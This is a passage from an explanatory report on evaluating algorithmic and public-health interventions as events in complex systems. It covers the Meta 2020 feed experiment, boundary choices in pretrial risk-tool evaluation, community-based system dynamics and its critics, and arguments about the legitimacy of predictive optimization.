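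Longer follow-up can change a trial's conclusion. *Does Job Search Assistance Really Raise Employment?*, by Cottier, Flueckiger and colleagues, describes a randomised pilot in which job-search help raised employment in the first year, made no difference in the second and lowered it in the third. People who received help found work sooner but also lost it sooner. The employment gains in the French programme had also disappeared after twelve months, according to a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials.

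Effects can also grow over time. Moore and colleagues give the example of safer cycling routes, which may attract only a few extra cyclists at first. As drivers get used to seeing cyclists, the roads become safer still, and more people start to cycle. Evaluators should therefore set follow-up dates according to how quickly people are likely to respond. The researchers who tested Learning Together, an anti-bullying programme, measured its results at two and three years because they were unsure how long a school would take to change.

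A trial can also alter the behaviour it measures. Liu and colleagues point out that clinicians may pay more attention to a tool while researchers are watching, and that a score may stand out because it is shown in only some cases.

### A feed that changed during its own test

Before the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta assigned a random sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a feed that showed the newest posts first, while other users kept the usual algorithmically ranked feed. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess and others, 2023) reports that people with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content. Grossmann (2023), summarising the work in *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, writes that the change of feed did not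 alter their political attitudes.

Many readers took this to mean that the algorithm was fairly harmless, or even protective. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) objected in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the algorithm had changed during the experiment, which ran from September 24 to December 23, 2020. Around the election on November 3, Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures, some meant to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. The comparison group therefore used a feed altered by these emergency measures for a good part of the trial.

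Guess and colleagues had reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 per cent lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Using a separate Meta dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24 per cent after the election. For every 100 untrustworthy posts in the chronological feed, an algorithmic feed of the same length would contain about 59. If the emergency measures had cut that number by 24 per cent throughout the trial, the algorithm would have shown about 78 without them, and its advantage would shrink from 41 per cent to 22. The measures covered only part of the trial, and the two studies defined "untrustworthy" differently, so 22 per cent is a rough illustration and not a corrected result.

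The emergency measures didn't undo the randomisation. Both groups lived through the same election, and the trial still compared a chronological feed with the feed Meta was running at the time. But it would be a mistake to apply the result to Facebook's algorithm in an ordinary month. Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that a different ranking system might give different results, but they didn't report the 63 changes, so readers couldn't tell how unusual the baseline was.

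The dispute later widened to Meta's role in the research. In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025) denied that such collaborations had let industry partners control how researchers coded their variables. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* maintains that none of the original publications explicitly mentioned the emergency measures, which it says raises doubts about the data. A dated public record of changes to the feed would have settled much of the argument. A county testing a risk tool could keep a similar record of software updates, new judges and changes in the law.

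Even a complete record would not make the experiment repeatable because, as Munger argues in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, the company and the politics of 2020 are gone. Researchers can still run new experiments, but *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), from New York University's research centre CSMaP, notes that they usually need the platform's cooperation and rarely get it. It discusses a 2025 experiment in which changing how prominently a feed displayed hostile partisan posts altered users' feelings about the other party. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre España thought this directly challenged the 2023 result. The two results may be compatible, since demoting hostile posts is a different treatment from sorting every post by time.

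Even with a perfectly stable algorithm, the trial could have estimated only the effect of changing one person's feed, not the effect of changing everybody's. The people with chronological feeds still had friends, journalists and politicians who used the ranked one. If ranking leads politicians to write angrier posts, both groups saw those posts.

### What public health has learned

Public health researchers have struggled with these problems for longer than people who evaluate algorithms. The UK's Medical Research Council published guidance on "complex interventions" in 2000. It set out stages leading to a randomised trial of a fully standardised programme, and warned against letting the programme change once the evaluation had begun. The 2008 version acknowledged that trials are often impractical and gave more weight to studying how staff deliver a programme. The 2021 revision moved further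 towards the systems view by telling researchers to ask how an intervention interacts with its setting and helps to change a system, as well as whether it achieves its intended outcome.

Moore and colleagues wrote while that revision was under way. They start from Hawe's idea of interventions as events in systems, but think evaluating a whole system may be neither possible nor necessary. They advise using systems thinking to decide which uncertainties matter most and when to measure them. They also warn against judging an ambitious change by a short pilot. In one trial of an obesity programme, the intended changes to schools took the full three and a half years of the study, so a pilot of a few months would have made the programme look unworkable.

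Three problems remain open. Researchers need more worked examples of using systems methods to design interventions. They also need criteria for deciding when an ambitious change is ready for a full evaluation, since people may resist it at first and accept it later. Finally, they need ways to judge a change meant to improve many things at once, and to work out from process data whether it would succeed elsewhere. All three problems apply to a county that redesigns its bail system around a risk tool.

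The record since then suggests the last problem is the hardest. McGill, Er and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of public health interventions from a complex systems perspective*, found 74 evaluations that reported using systems methods. Forty-five included a system diagram. Many simulated policies that nobody had yet introduced, and many others described how a programme was put into practice. The review lists only four as impact evaluations, meaning they tried to measure an intervention's real-world effects.

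One of the four studies compared friendships among six- and seven-year-olds before and after eight hours of mindfulness and group activities, with a control group. Two looked for combinations of local conditions associated with better health outcomes in English districts. The fourth, on Britain's tax on sugary drinks, was still in progress. The review found only four partly because it counted simulations separately and excluded studies that didn't use the language of systems. Even so, researchers had done far more to map and simulate systems than to measure what interventions did to them.

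### Do trials mislead?

Some critics think there is a reason for this shortage. McGill and colleagues cite Mowles, who argues that impact evaluations take too little account of how complex and unpredictable human interaction is. The job applicants show that this worry is justified for trials that randomise individuals who compete with one another. But researchers discovered the displacement in France by running a better trial. On the whole, complexity seems to be a reason to randomise larger units and follow them for longer, rather than to stop randomising.

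Moore and colleagues take roughly this position. They regard trials as the most reliable way to measure change when researchers can assign a programme to people or to bounded units such as schools, and can be fairly confident that the treated ones don't influence the others. They also concede to the critics that the demand for certainty has arguably led researchers to favour small changes that are easy to test and disturb very little.

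The critics have a stronger case when there is only one unit. Nobody can randomise a national bail law among countries, or a credit score that every bank already uses. Evaluators must then rely on comparisons over time, simulations and measurements of individual links, all of which depend on more assumptions than randomisation does.

Leaving claims about systems untested is also dangerous. When governments proposed to ban smoking in workplaces, opponents predicted that smokers would smoke more at home, near their children. This was a reasonable systems hypothesis, and Moore and colleagues report that the tobacco industry used such predictions to create doubt about the bans. Researchers compared household smoking rules and children's exposure to smoke before and after the laws, and found that smoke-free homes became more common. A series of before-and-after studies was enough to test the prediction,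 without a trial or a model of the whole tobacco system.

### What could count against a complex-systems account

The prediction about smoking at home was useful because it could turn out to be false. Many complex-systems accounts of a deployment are too loose to be proved false. In Moore and colleagues' summary of the theory, people in a disrupted system may settle down either by absorbing the new practice or by "washing it out". Someone using this theory can therefore say that a court absorbed a risk tool if the court changed, that it washed the tool out if nothing changed, and that the feedback may be slow if the results are unclear after two years. An account that fits all of these outcomes gives a county no reason to expect one rather than another.

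Supporters can make their account testable by stating in advance who will respond, in which direction, by how much and by when. For example, a supporter might predict that in counties like the imaginary one where police refilled the jail with minor offenders, such arrests will refill at least half of the emptied places within two years. Researchers could introduce the tool in a random selection of counties and count the places refilled this way by the end of the second year. If the arrests had refilled 5 per cent of the places, with a confidence interval from 0 to 12 per cent, the prediction would be wrong. Because the prediction included a deadline, the supporter couldn't defend it by saying that the researchers should have waited longer.

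A simpler account, in which the tool affects each case separately, also makes predictions. The effect per defendant should be the same whether judges see scores for a tenth of defendants or for all of them. Defendants without scores should be unaffected. The effect should be as large in the third year as in the first, and it should disappear when the county withdraws the tool. If a precise study confirmed all four predictions, it would be strong evidence against a complex-systems account of that deployment, although society as a whole might still be a complex adaptive system. A small study that merely failed to detect interference would be weak evidence. The same is true of the French trial, which did not find that displacement grew with the share of people helped.

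Even if the simpler account failed, that would not be enough to establish the complex one. The example of the 200 applicants has a fixed number of jobs but no adaptation, and the urn model of police patrols has no adaptation either. To show adaptation in a court, researchers would need evidence that people had changed the rules they act on, such as defence lawyers making different arguments after seeing how judges used the scores.

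## Where the system ends and who draws the line

Evaluators have to decide that defence lawyers belong in the study before they can find out whether those lawyers have changed their arguments. They could instead include only the judge, or extend the study to defendants' families. Selbst and colleagues warned designers against drawing the boundary too tightly, a mistake they called the framing trap. But a wider boundary also leaves things out, so the same criticism applies to it, and there is no obvious place to stop widening it.

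### Each boundary leaves something out

Suppose a county's risk tool leads judges to jail 100 more defendants for 30 days each. Whether this does more good than harm depends on how far the evaluators look (these are invented figures):

| Boundary | What the evaluators now see | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Its predictions are right 70 per cent of the time | None, because a prediction alone does nothing |
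| The judge | The extra detentions prevent missed hearings and arrests worth $400,000 | +$400,000 |
| The jail | 3,000 extra days in jail, at $100 a day | +$100,000 |
| Families | 40 defendants lose $4,000 each in wages | −$60,000 |
| Housing | 10 households lose their homes, at a cost of $5,000 each | −$110,000 |
| Politics | A scandal over the jail, or a crime by someone released, may change the bail law | Unknown |

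Nobody can finish this exercise, because a complete model would have to contain the whole county and everywhere its people have dealings. But leaving something out is a mistake only if including it would change the decision. The evaluators can stop once nothing outside the boundary could plausibly reverse the verdict. Here, including the families changes the verdict, but adding housing does not.

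This rule will often be enough, but it has two weaknesses. First, the evaluators may have no idea how large an effect is, as with politics in the last row. Second, the families' wages count against the tool only if the county thinks they should. A county treasurer responsible only for the budget would count effects only as far as the jail and correctly report a gain of $100,000.

### Modelling a problem instead of a system

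System dynamicists try to avoid the regress by aiming "to model problems, not the whole system", as Martin and colleagues put it. They begin with a reference mode, usually a graph of how some quantity has changed, how people want it to change and how they fear it will. It shows the present state, the goal and the gap between them.

A court administrator might graph missed hearings, which have risen from 10 to 15 per 100 in five years. She wants them to fall to 8 and fears they will reach 20. Her model needs whatever helps explain that curve, such as bus routes, working hours and judges' decisions, but it can leave out the school budget. A defendants' group studying the same courts might instead graph the number of people in jail because they can't pay bail. Their model needs bail amounts and wages, and bus routes matter less.

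Once modellers have chosen the curve, they should include everything relevant to it, including factors they have no data on, and nothing else. Leaving such a factor out amounts to assuming its effect is zero, which is probably the worst guess available. Modellers also "challenge the clouds" at the edge of a diagram by asking whether what lies beyond them really has no further effect.

Martin and colleagues warn against choosing the curve just because data for it exist. Courts record every missed hearing, but often nobody records who lost a job while in jail. In their lending example, they ask whether modellers should track borrowers' financial well-being instead of credit scores. Modellers can therefore use a reference mode to decide where to draw the system's boundary, but somebody still has to choose between the administrator's graph and that of the defendants' group, because a simulation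 cannot make that choice.

### Boundaries as value judgements

The American systems theorist C. West Churchman wanted planners to "sweep in" more and more aspects of a situation and so get closer to a view of the whole. Werner Ulrich, a Swiss social scientist who built on Churchman's work, thought planners should stop claiming to have such a view. In *Critical Systems Heuristics*, Ulrich and Reynolds (2020) argue that every description of a situation is selective, and that once people act on it, the selection serves some people better than others. Planners can't avoid this, but they can make their choices visible so that others can challenge them.

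Ulrich's method for doing so, developed in the 1980s, consists of 12 questions about motivation, power, knowledge and legitimacy, with three questions on each. People answer every question twice, once for how things are and once for how they ought to be. For a pretrial tool, the answers might look like this, with a defendants' group supplying the last column:

| Question | How things are | How they ought to be |
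|---|---|---|
| 1. Whose interests does the tool serve? | The court's and the public's | Defendants' and their families' too |
| 2. What is its purpose? | Fewer missed hearings | Fewer missed hearings and fewer people in jail |
| 3. What counts as success? | The rate of missed hearings | That rate, and the jobs and homes people keep |
| 4. Who can change that measure? | The chief judge | A board that includes former defendants |
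| 5. What do the decision-makers control? | The threshold and the software contract | Money for reminders and bus fares too |
| 6. What is outside their control? | The bail law and the police | An independent audit as well |
| 7. Who counts as an expert? | Statisticians and the vendor | People who have been through a bail hearing too |
| 8. What knowledge counts? | Arrest and court records | People's reasons for missing court too |
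| 9. What is supposed to guarantee success? | The tool's accuracy | A trial with and without the tool |
| 10. Who speaks for people affected but not involved? | Nobody | Public defenders and a tenants' group |
| 11. How can those people challenge the planners' assumptions? | By appealing against one bail decision | By challenging the use of the tool |
| 12. Whose idea of improvement prevails? | The court's | One that the county has debated in public |

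People disagree about the boundary where the two columns differ. The third question would show that the treasurer chose to draw the boundary at the jail, and the tenth would prompt someone to ask about the families.

Ulrich (2022), in *Assessing assumptions about boundaries with critical systems heuristics*, insists that the questions are not a technique for finding the right boundary, because no method can claim to know it. He treats the choice of which boundary people should act on as a matter of legitimacy, which democratic institutions should settle once everyone can see what each proposal leaves out.

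Whose losses should count seems to be a political question, but part of any dispute about boundaries is factual. If detention causes ten households to lose their homes, a model that assumes it causes none to do so is wrong, even if the county adopted it democratically. The county should try to measure such effects first and then debate how much weight to give them.

The wording of the method's questions is also a practical problem. A student who had tried the method in interviews commented under Ulrich's article that people liked the idea but found the questions "wordy and inaccessible". Ulrich replied that most people can manage with a short version once they understand the purpose. But Ulrich wants every school leaver to learn the method, so it matters if ordinary people find the wording hard.

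### What a Dutch tender left out

Designers often learn about a system's setting from a document somebody else wrote. In *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, De Troya, Kernahan and colleagues (2025) study what such documents omit. They define a misabstraction as a representation that leaves out critical information about its setting and so causes problems when people use it there.

De Troya and colleagues studied a call for bids from the UWV, the Dutch public employment service, for software to match jobseekers with vacancies using a standard list of skills. They analysed the six of its 17 documents that covered the system's requirements, looking for omissions in four frames.

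The algorithmic frame covers the model, its data and its measures of performance. The tender claimed that standardised data would improve the quality of the matches, but it didn't define how to measure quality or set a minimum. It also didn't require the supplier to check whether the matches were worse for some groups than for others. A supplier could therefore deliver useless recommendations and still meet the specification.

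The operational frame covers the people who work with the software. Caseworkers could send the supplier feedback on the matches, but it was unclear whether they could see why the system had made a match. If they couldn't, they might have little useful to say, and the developers might take their silence to mean that nothing was wrong.

In the organisational frame, which covers the surrounding procedures, the tender included no way for jobseekers to complain about the system and no training for the staff who would handle complaints. In the institutional frame, which covers laws and norms, the tender dealt with privacy law in some detail but didn't mention discrimination law.

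An omission in one frame can cause problems in another. If nobody tells the supplier to consider discrimination, the supplier may not test for it. Some jobseekers may then see fewer suitable vacancies and, with nowhere else to complain, go to a caseworker who can't explain the matches either.

All of this is prediction, because nobody had built the system yet. De Troya and colleagues accept that the UWV may already have a complaints procedure and may say that it follows discrimination law anyway. A conscientious supplier might also test for bias without being asked. But the agency evidently knew how to write legal duties into a tender, since it did so for privacy, and doing the same for discrimination would have taken little effort.

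The concept of misabstraction doesn't stop the regress, because analysts still have to judge which omissions are critical, and De Troya and colleagues concede that their method may not find them all. But their case suggests another way to deal with things outside a model. The UWV only has to put complaints and discrimination law in the contract, not simulate them. Likewise, a county can't model every defendant's housing, but it can make sure a defendant has the chance to tell the judge that she would lose her flat if she spent a month in jail.

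De Troya and colleagues add that what a specification leaves out depends on who has the power to write it, and that those who write it may impose their own priorities without realising it. One remedy is to involve other people before writing the specification.

### Building the model with the people it affects

Martin and colleagues call their version of this remedy collaborative causal theory formation. Product teams base their main decisions on theories of what causes a problem, but they usually don't write these theories down, so nobody can test or improve them. The people most exposed to a bad outcome rarely have a say while the team is still deciding what to build.

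The proposal is for everyone concerned to set out their theories, compare them and combine them into a fuller one. The suggested method is community-based system dynamics, in which people who live with a problem learn to model it themselves. For a pretrial tool, it might go like this:

1. Facilitators teach judges, former defendants, relatives and the product team the basic ideas of stocks and feedback loops.
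2. The group draws a reference mode and so decides whether the problem is missed hearings, the number of people in jail or something else.
3. Participants draw causal loop diagrams. A relative might add a loop in which jail costs someone a job, the lost wages lead to eviction, and court letters then go to the wrong address.
4. The group turns the diagrams into a simulation, using people's own estimates where there are no data, and tests policies such as a lower threshold or free bus fares.
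5. The results show who is missing. If eviction matters, the next session needs a landlord or a housing officer.
6. The team puts the combined theory into the product's requirements, and only then chooses its data and the type of model.

The participants end up with graphs, diagrams and perhaps a simulation, but they are also supposed to learn to model other problems without help. This distinguishes the method from ordinary consultation, in which experts collect people's opinions and build the model themselves. Martin reports that community groups have learned the basics and started drawing diagrams within two hours.

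A companion paper, *Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics* (Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2020), argues that involving the community in formulating the problem could probably have prevented the bias in the American healthcare algorithm that treated past spending as a measure of need. Black patients could have pointed out the mistake. That is plausible, but the designers would also have needed a better measure of illness and an employer willing to let them use it.

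### Four calls about a diagnostic algorithm

The method has had one small published trial on medical algorithms. Kuhlberg, Headen and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing Community Engaged Approaches to Identifying Structural Drivers of Racial Bias*, describe four monthly video calls that grew out of a conference held by Data for Black Lives. Three organisers ran the calls. Eight other people took part, with two to six on each call, and only one of them attended all four.

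The organisers began with a reference mode taken from news coverage, the accuracy of an algorithm that detects disease. During the first call, the participants replaced it with the share of sick people who receive effective treatment. The question "Where are the people?" came up because the early model contained little more than an algorithm and its data.

The revised model followed patients from first symptoms through screening and treatment to recovery or death. It also included trust in medicine, which depended on how many deaths and successful treatments people remembered. Participants said from experience that bad memories last longer, so people in the model took twice as long to forget a death as a success. Black Americans in the model started with less trust and more remembered deaths, to reflect abuses such as the Tuskegee study.

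The organisers published a table of what the model explained, what it took as given and what it left out. Trust and the algorithm's performance were in the first group, and insurance coverage was in the second. The model left out the quality of treatment and false positives, which are healthy people whom the algorithm labels as sick. Leaving them out makes extra screening look safer than it may be, but readers of the table can see the omission and object to it.

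In a 20-year simulation, a campaign that raised screening by 15 per cent increased the share of Black patients treated by only about 2 per cent. Because the algorithm had not improved, more screening also led to more missed diagnoses and more deaths that people remembered. Publicising successful treatments increased that share slightly more and raised trust much more.

In one version, the developers collected more training data for each racial group until the algorithm seemed accurate enough for that group. This helped less than relying on the average across groups, even though it sounds fairer. It helped less because the algorithm seemed to work better for Black patients when it actually worked worse.

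Suppose, for example, that an algorithm detects the disease in 80 of 100 sick white patients and 70 of 100 sick Black patients. Half of the 20 white patients it misses come back when they get worse, so doctors learn of 80 correct results and 10 errors, an apparent success rate of 89 per cent. Only 6 of the 30 Black patients it misses come back, perhaps because they trust doctors less, so doctors learn of 70 correct results and 6 errors, an apparent rate of 92 per cent.

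This is a good argument for including trust in the model, and a hospital could check it by following up patients who tested negative. The simulated percentages deserve much less weight. Kuhlberg and colleagues say the results are sensitive to how they modelled trust, and that it is optimistic to assume developers keep improving an algorithm after its release. Eight people recruited through a conference are also not a representative sample of patients, and the organisers built most of the model themselves between calls.

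Kuhlberg and colleagues don't report that anyone changed an algorithm as a result, and there seems to be no published case in which community-based system dynamics has changed a machine-learning product. The nearest is Perspective API, a widely used toxic-comment classifier made by Jigsaw, a Google unit. Martin says Jigsaw used the Google team's "structured societal context knowledge approach" to prepare data and evaluate the model, aiming to reduce bias. But Martin doesn't say whether community members built diagrams for it, or what changed in the classifier. The case for the method therefore rests on its uses in other fields, such as public health, and on the plausibility of the argument.

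### Participation without power

Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation uses the appearance of participation to legitimise its plans. They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. People do the work when they label images or correct a system's mistakes, often unpaid and without knowing it. In consultation, designers ask people for their views during a short project. Participation as justice requires a long partnership that benefits both sides.

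Sloane and colleagues cite Martin and colleagues' work under the heading of consultation. Martin and colleagues want communities to be partners and to keep the modelling skills afterwards, and they warn against treating people as "mere informants", so they could fairly object to that label. But the only published trial of their approach on medical algorithms consisted of four calls, which looks more like consultation than a lasting partnership.

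Participation is also expensive to repeat. A vendor can sell a risk tool to another county at almost no extra cost, but each new set of workshops costs about as much as the last. If each set cost $50,000, workshops in 200 counties would cost $10 million. Martin and colleagues admit they haven't shown how a global company could use their method at scale, and they tell product teams to expect a "painstaking journey". Counties could pay for the workshops instead, which makes some sense because they choose the threshold and decide whether to offer bus fares.

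The more basic criticism concerns power. In *Power to the People?*, Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) quote Sherry Arnstein's 1969 argument that participation without a redistribution of power is "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless". William Isaac and Vinodkumar Prabhakaran co-wrote both this paper and the earlier proposal for collaborative causal theory formation, so the criticism comes partly from within the same group.

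Birhane and colleagues describe a project in New Zealand that gave participants real control. Over ten days in 2018, Māori speakers recorded and annotated 300 hours of speech, enough to build tools such as speech recognition. They then refused to share the data with companies, arguing that Māori people should build any such technology and be the first to benefit from it. More than 400 people organised themselves online to improve machine translation for African languages, but companies may be able to profit from their work without giving anything back. The speakers in New Zealand could refuse because they held the data. The people on Kuhlberg and colleagues' calls seem to have had no comparable control over a diagnostic product.

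A detailed model of a vulnerable group can also help people who want to exploit that group, as Martin and colleagues themselves warn. If a simulation showed that most defendants lose their jobs after four days in jail, a prosecutor would know when to offer a harsh plea deal. Martin and colleagues propose working with communities as partners, but partnership alone won't keep a published diagram from people who would misuse it. Participants would need the right to decide what to publish and what to withhold.

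Members of a community also disagree with each other, and Birhane and colleagues note that calling a group a "community" can hide differences of power within it. In the same neighbourhood, a defendant's mother may want him home before trial while the woman he is accused of attacking wants him in jail. The people who come to a workshop may represent neither of them. Those with the least time, literacy or connections tend not to come, and defendants who are in jail can't.

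Combining everyone's theories into one diagram could hide such disagreements. It may be better to keep two models and see whether they imply different policies. The county can sometimes settle a disagreement about causes by experiment, for example by sending reminders to a random half of defendants, but no experiment will settle how much risk to accept for the sake of a defendant's liberty. Birhane and colleagues argue that participation organised by private companies can't substitute for democratic politics, least of all where the state uses force. A workshop can help legislators understand what a risk tool would do to defendants' families, but they still have to decide how much those effects should count.

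## Who intervenes, for whom, and who answers for the result

The word "intervention" makes deploying a model sound like a doctor treating a patient for a disease that both want cured. Critics object to this comparison on three grounds. People may disagree about what the problem is, and whoever deploys the model is part of the situation. The institution may have no right to impose the model, even if it works. And if harm results from many people's combined actions, it may be hard to hold anyone responsible.

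### What problem does a risk tool solve?

To intervene usually means to step into a situation from outside and fix a problem. This assumes that the problem exists before anyone acts and that people broadly agree on what it is. If they don't agree, calling a risk tool an intervention implicitly accepts one side's account of what is wrong.

The political theorist Carol Bacchi (2012), in *Introducing the 'What's the Problem Represented to be?' approach*, identifies how people understand a problem by starting from their proposed solution, because what they propose to do reveals what they think needs to change. If an employer offers women training so that more of them win promotion, the offer implies that women lack training. Bacchi then asks what this understanding of the problem assumes, how it arose, what it leaves unexamined, what effects it has, and how people defend it or might replace it.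 Analysts are supposed to ask the same questions about their own proposals.

A pretrial tool scores defendants, which implies that the problem lies in certain defendants and in judges' inability to identify them. Suppose it labels 100 people high risk, and 30 of them would miss a hearing if released. For the court, the problem is 30 wasted hearings, with witnesses sent home. A defendant in the group would probably turn up, and she worries that a month in jail will make her lose her job or push her into pleading guilty. For bail reformers, the problem is that the county jails people it hasn't convicted. Some of them welcome the score as a replacement for money bail, while others think it gives judges a new excuse to detain people.

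The score is equally accurate under all of these accounts. With suitable records, the county could instead train a model to predict which defendants would lose their jobs if jailed, or which cases prosecutors will later drop. Bacchi's question about what a policy leaves unexamined is useful here because testing the existing score would not lead anyone to ask why the county predicts defendants' conduct instead of its own.

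Bacchi also makes the stronger claim that policies produce problems by giving them particular meanings, which affect how people live. After five years of scores, for example, judges and police might think of "high-risk defendants" as a kind of person. This is plausible but needs evidence, such as a comparison of how judges explain their decisions in courts with and without the tool.

The planning scholars Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber made a related argument in 1973, when they introduced the term "wicked problem". They held that such a problem cannot be definitively formulated, because each way of stating it already points towards a solution. If street crime results from too few police, the answer is more police, and if it results from unemployment, the answer is jobs. Planners also never know when they have finished, and they cannot run harmless trials, since every attempt changes people's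 lives.

Later researchers have doubted that "wicked problems" is a useful category. *Are wicked problems really so wicked?* surveyed policy experts, who saw few if any problems as having all the wicked attributes. *Problematizing 'wickedness'* rejects the concept altogether and argues that policy scholars already had better accounts of public problems.

Bacchi (2018), in *Troubling wicked problems*, argues that the concept doesn't go far enough, because people who call a problem wicked still treat it as a given, though a complicated one. Officials may then manage it through an endless series of decisions, or sacrifice democratic procedure for quick solutions. Problems that officials consider "tame" become routine and escape criticism. Missed hearings look tame because courts can count them, which may be one reason so few people ask whether a missed hearing should lead to jail at all.

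Martin and colleagues can reply that they never assumed agreement, because they define a problem as something that particular people perceive. They also place the people who fund and build a tool inside the system, which answers the complaint about outsiders. A county that changes its own courts is one of the parties, with budgets and reputations at stake.

Martin and colleagues give a less complete reply to the complaint about agreement, as their discussion of the American healthcare algorithm shows. Its designers wanted to improve care for patients with complex needs while reducing overall costs. Martin and colleagues criticise how the designers measured need, but not the aim of reducing costs. If the problem is that Black patients have too little access to doctors, the remedy might be more clinics and better insurance, which would probably raise spending. A better measure of illness would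 have repaired the algorithm without anyone having to consider that remedy.

Combining everyone's theories, as Martin and colleagues propose, might reveal such alternatives, but it can't settle a disagreement about aims. It is better to evaluate the tool against each party's account separately. An evaluator can report missed hearings, days in jail and jobs lost without deciding which of them is the problem. If the tool improves all three, people can support it for different reasons. If it reduces missed hearings by jailing more people, the county has intervened on the court's behalf and harmed defendants, and the evaluator should say so. Bacchi's questions won't settle what the county should do then, but they prevent it from treating the court's preferred measure as the only one.

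### Can a tool that works be illegitimate?

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical state that abolishes its minimum driving age. Teenagers must instead pass a driving test and have a low risk of accidents as predicted by a model. The state expects 15 per cent fewer accidents among teenage drivers, even with 10 per cent more of them on the road.

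In the story, the benefits soon shrink as families move to wealthier neighbourhoods to get better scores and teenagers rated as safe become less careful drivers. But some of the complaints would remain even if the roads stayed safer. Parents can't plan because they don't know when a child will qualify, and a teenager who fails can't find out why. An age limit is also a crude way to judge a driver, but everyone knows it in advance and eventually reaches it.

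Wang and colleagues use the term "predictive optimization" for systems that use machine learning to predict an individual's future and then make a decision about that individual. COMPAS is an example. Software that chooses which areas to patrol doesn't count, because it makes no decisions about individuals, and nor does software that applies eligibility rules officials wrote by hand. The argument against these systems runs roughly as follows:

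1. Institutions justify them by promising accuracy, fairness and efficiency, and the public accepts them on that basis. A system that fails to deliver doesn't meet even the minimum conditions for legitimacy.
2. Seven flaws recur because they arise from the ordinary steps of building and using such a model. Engineers can't remove them without losing much of what made the approach attractive.
3. People should therefore presume that a new system is illegitimate until its developer shows otherwise.

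This report has already discussed most of the flaws in other forms, such as the difference between predicting risk and choosing a useful treatment, or the incentive to game a score. It has not yet discussed the staff time that appeals take. Developers promise to save staff time, but people can challenge a decision only if someone explains the model, checks the data and reviews the case. The more of this work an institution does, the less time it saves.

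To test the second step, Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 possible examples and examined eight of them closely. They report at least partial evidence of every flaw in every system. However, they count evidence about a similar system and their own reasoning as partial evidence. All seven entries for Velogica, a life insurance model, are of this kind. The researchers also chose the eight systems for their importance and wide use. The results justify asking any developer about the seven flaws, but they don't establish that another system will have them all.

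Wang and colleagues seem to have softened their conclusion between versions. They called predictive optimization "presumptively illegitimate" in their February 2023 draft, and they still call it illegitimate by default on their project's website. In the abstract of the 2024 published version, they argue that it fails "on its own terms". This is a claim about performance, so it can be rebutted by showing that a system performs well.

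The Utah trial of the PSA is a reasonable test, because judges who saw the tool's recommendations released more defendants without cash bail and the trial detected no rise in arrests. The PSA isn't a pure example of predictive optimization, since its formula is simple and a judge makes the decision, but it does predict what individuals will do. Some of the seven objections are weak against it. For instance, the trial measured the tool's effect on decisions, and a defence lawyer can check the nine facts that go into the score.

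The PSA still faces other objections. It predicts arrests, which are not the same as crimes. Wang and colleagues also cite evidence that violent reoffending in some places that use the tool is less than a tenth as common as in the data used to build it, so its thresholds lead courts there to detain too many people. Utah's results therefore help to rebut the presumption in Utah, but a county with far less violence would need its own evidence.

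The discussion so far concerns whether a tool works as promised. The claim that good results aren't enough needs a further premise, which Wang and colleagues mention but don't rely on: people under an institution's power are entitled to reasons, to a chance to object, and to rules made by someone with the authority to make them. Suppose a tool reduces the number of defendants in jail from 30 to 25 in every 100, with no increase in missed hearings or crime. Eight people go free whom the judge would otherwise have jailed, and three go to jail whom she would have released. The lower total is not a reason to jail those three. They have little to complain about beyond the decision itself if the judge can tell each of them why she made it and listen to their response. But if she can only cite a secret formula, they have a serious complaint, which a larger study of the tool's results wouldn't weaken.

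Supporters of the interventionist approach can reply that evaluators should count reasons and fair hearings among a tool's effects, and compare them with what happens without the tool, since a judge working alone may also explain her decisions badly. This reply answers much of the objection. But anything an evaluator counts as a benefit can be outweighed by other benefits, so enough prevented crimes could justify abolishing the hearing. Someone who thinks a hearing is a right will reject that trade, as most legal systems do at least in part. A county therefore needs evidence about a tool's effects to decide whether to use it, but good effects alone don't justify its use.

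The objection matters more in some settings than in others. Wang and colleagues would demand much less of a travel agency that uses predictions to choose who sees its advertisements. They would demand the most of a public body that imposes a serious burden on people who can't go elsewhere. A defendant, for example, can't choose a different court the way a rejected job applicant can try another employer.

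### Deciding not to deploy

Selbst and colleagues urged designers to consider whether a problem needs technology. Not deploying a tool can mean keeping the existing decision-maker, changing or abolishing the decision, or ending the shortage that made someone want a ranking.

In 2020 California's voters rejected Proposition 25, which would have replaced cash bail with risk assessments. Liu and colleagues report that advocacy groups had objected to inaccuracy and bias in the assessments. But the vote also kept cash bail, so defendants who couldn't pay continued to wait in jail. Deciding not to deploy a system also has effects, and voters needed to compare the two systems with each other as well as with something better than both.

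Careful thought is sometimes enough to reject a tool before it is used. Wang and colleagues describe a proposal to allocate donated kidneys by predicting how long each patient would live after a transplant. It failed partly because patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have had a better chance of a transplant, which would have given people less reason to look after their kidneys. In other cases the objections came later. Oregon dropped a child-welfare screening tool after critics published evidence of racial bias in a similar one, and Epic stopped selling its one-size-fits-all sepsis model.

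Where there are more qualified applicants than places, Wang and colleagues suggest a partial lottery, which sets a minimum standard and then draws names from those who meet it. A university that can't predict well who will do best would at least be honest about that if it used a lottery. Wang and colleagues doubt that a lottery would suit bail, where people in the same position have a strong claim to the same treatment.

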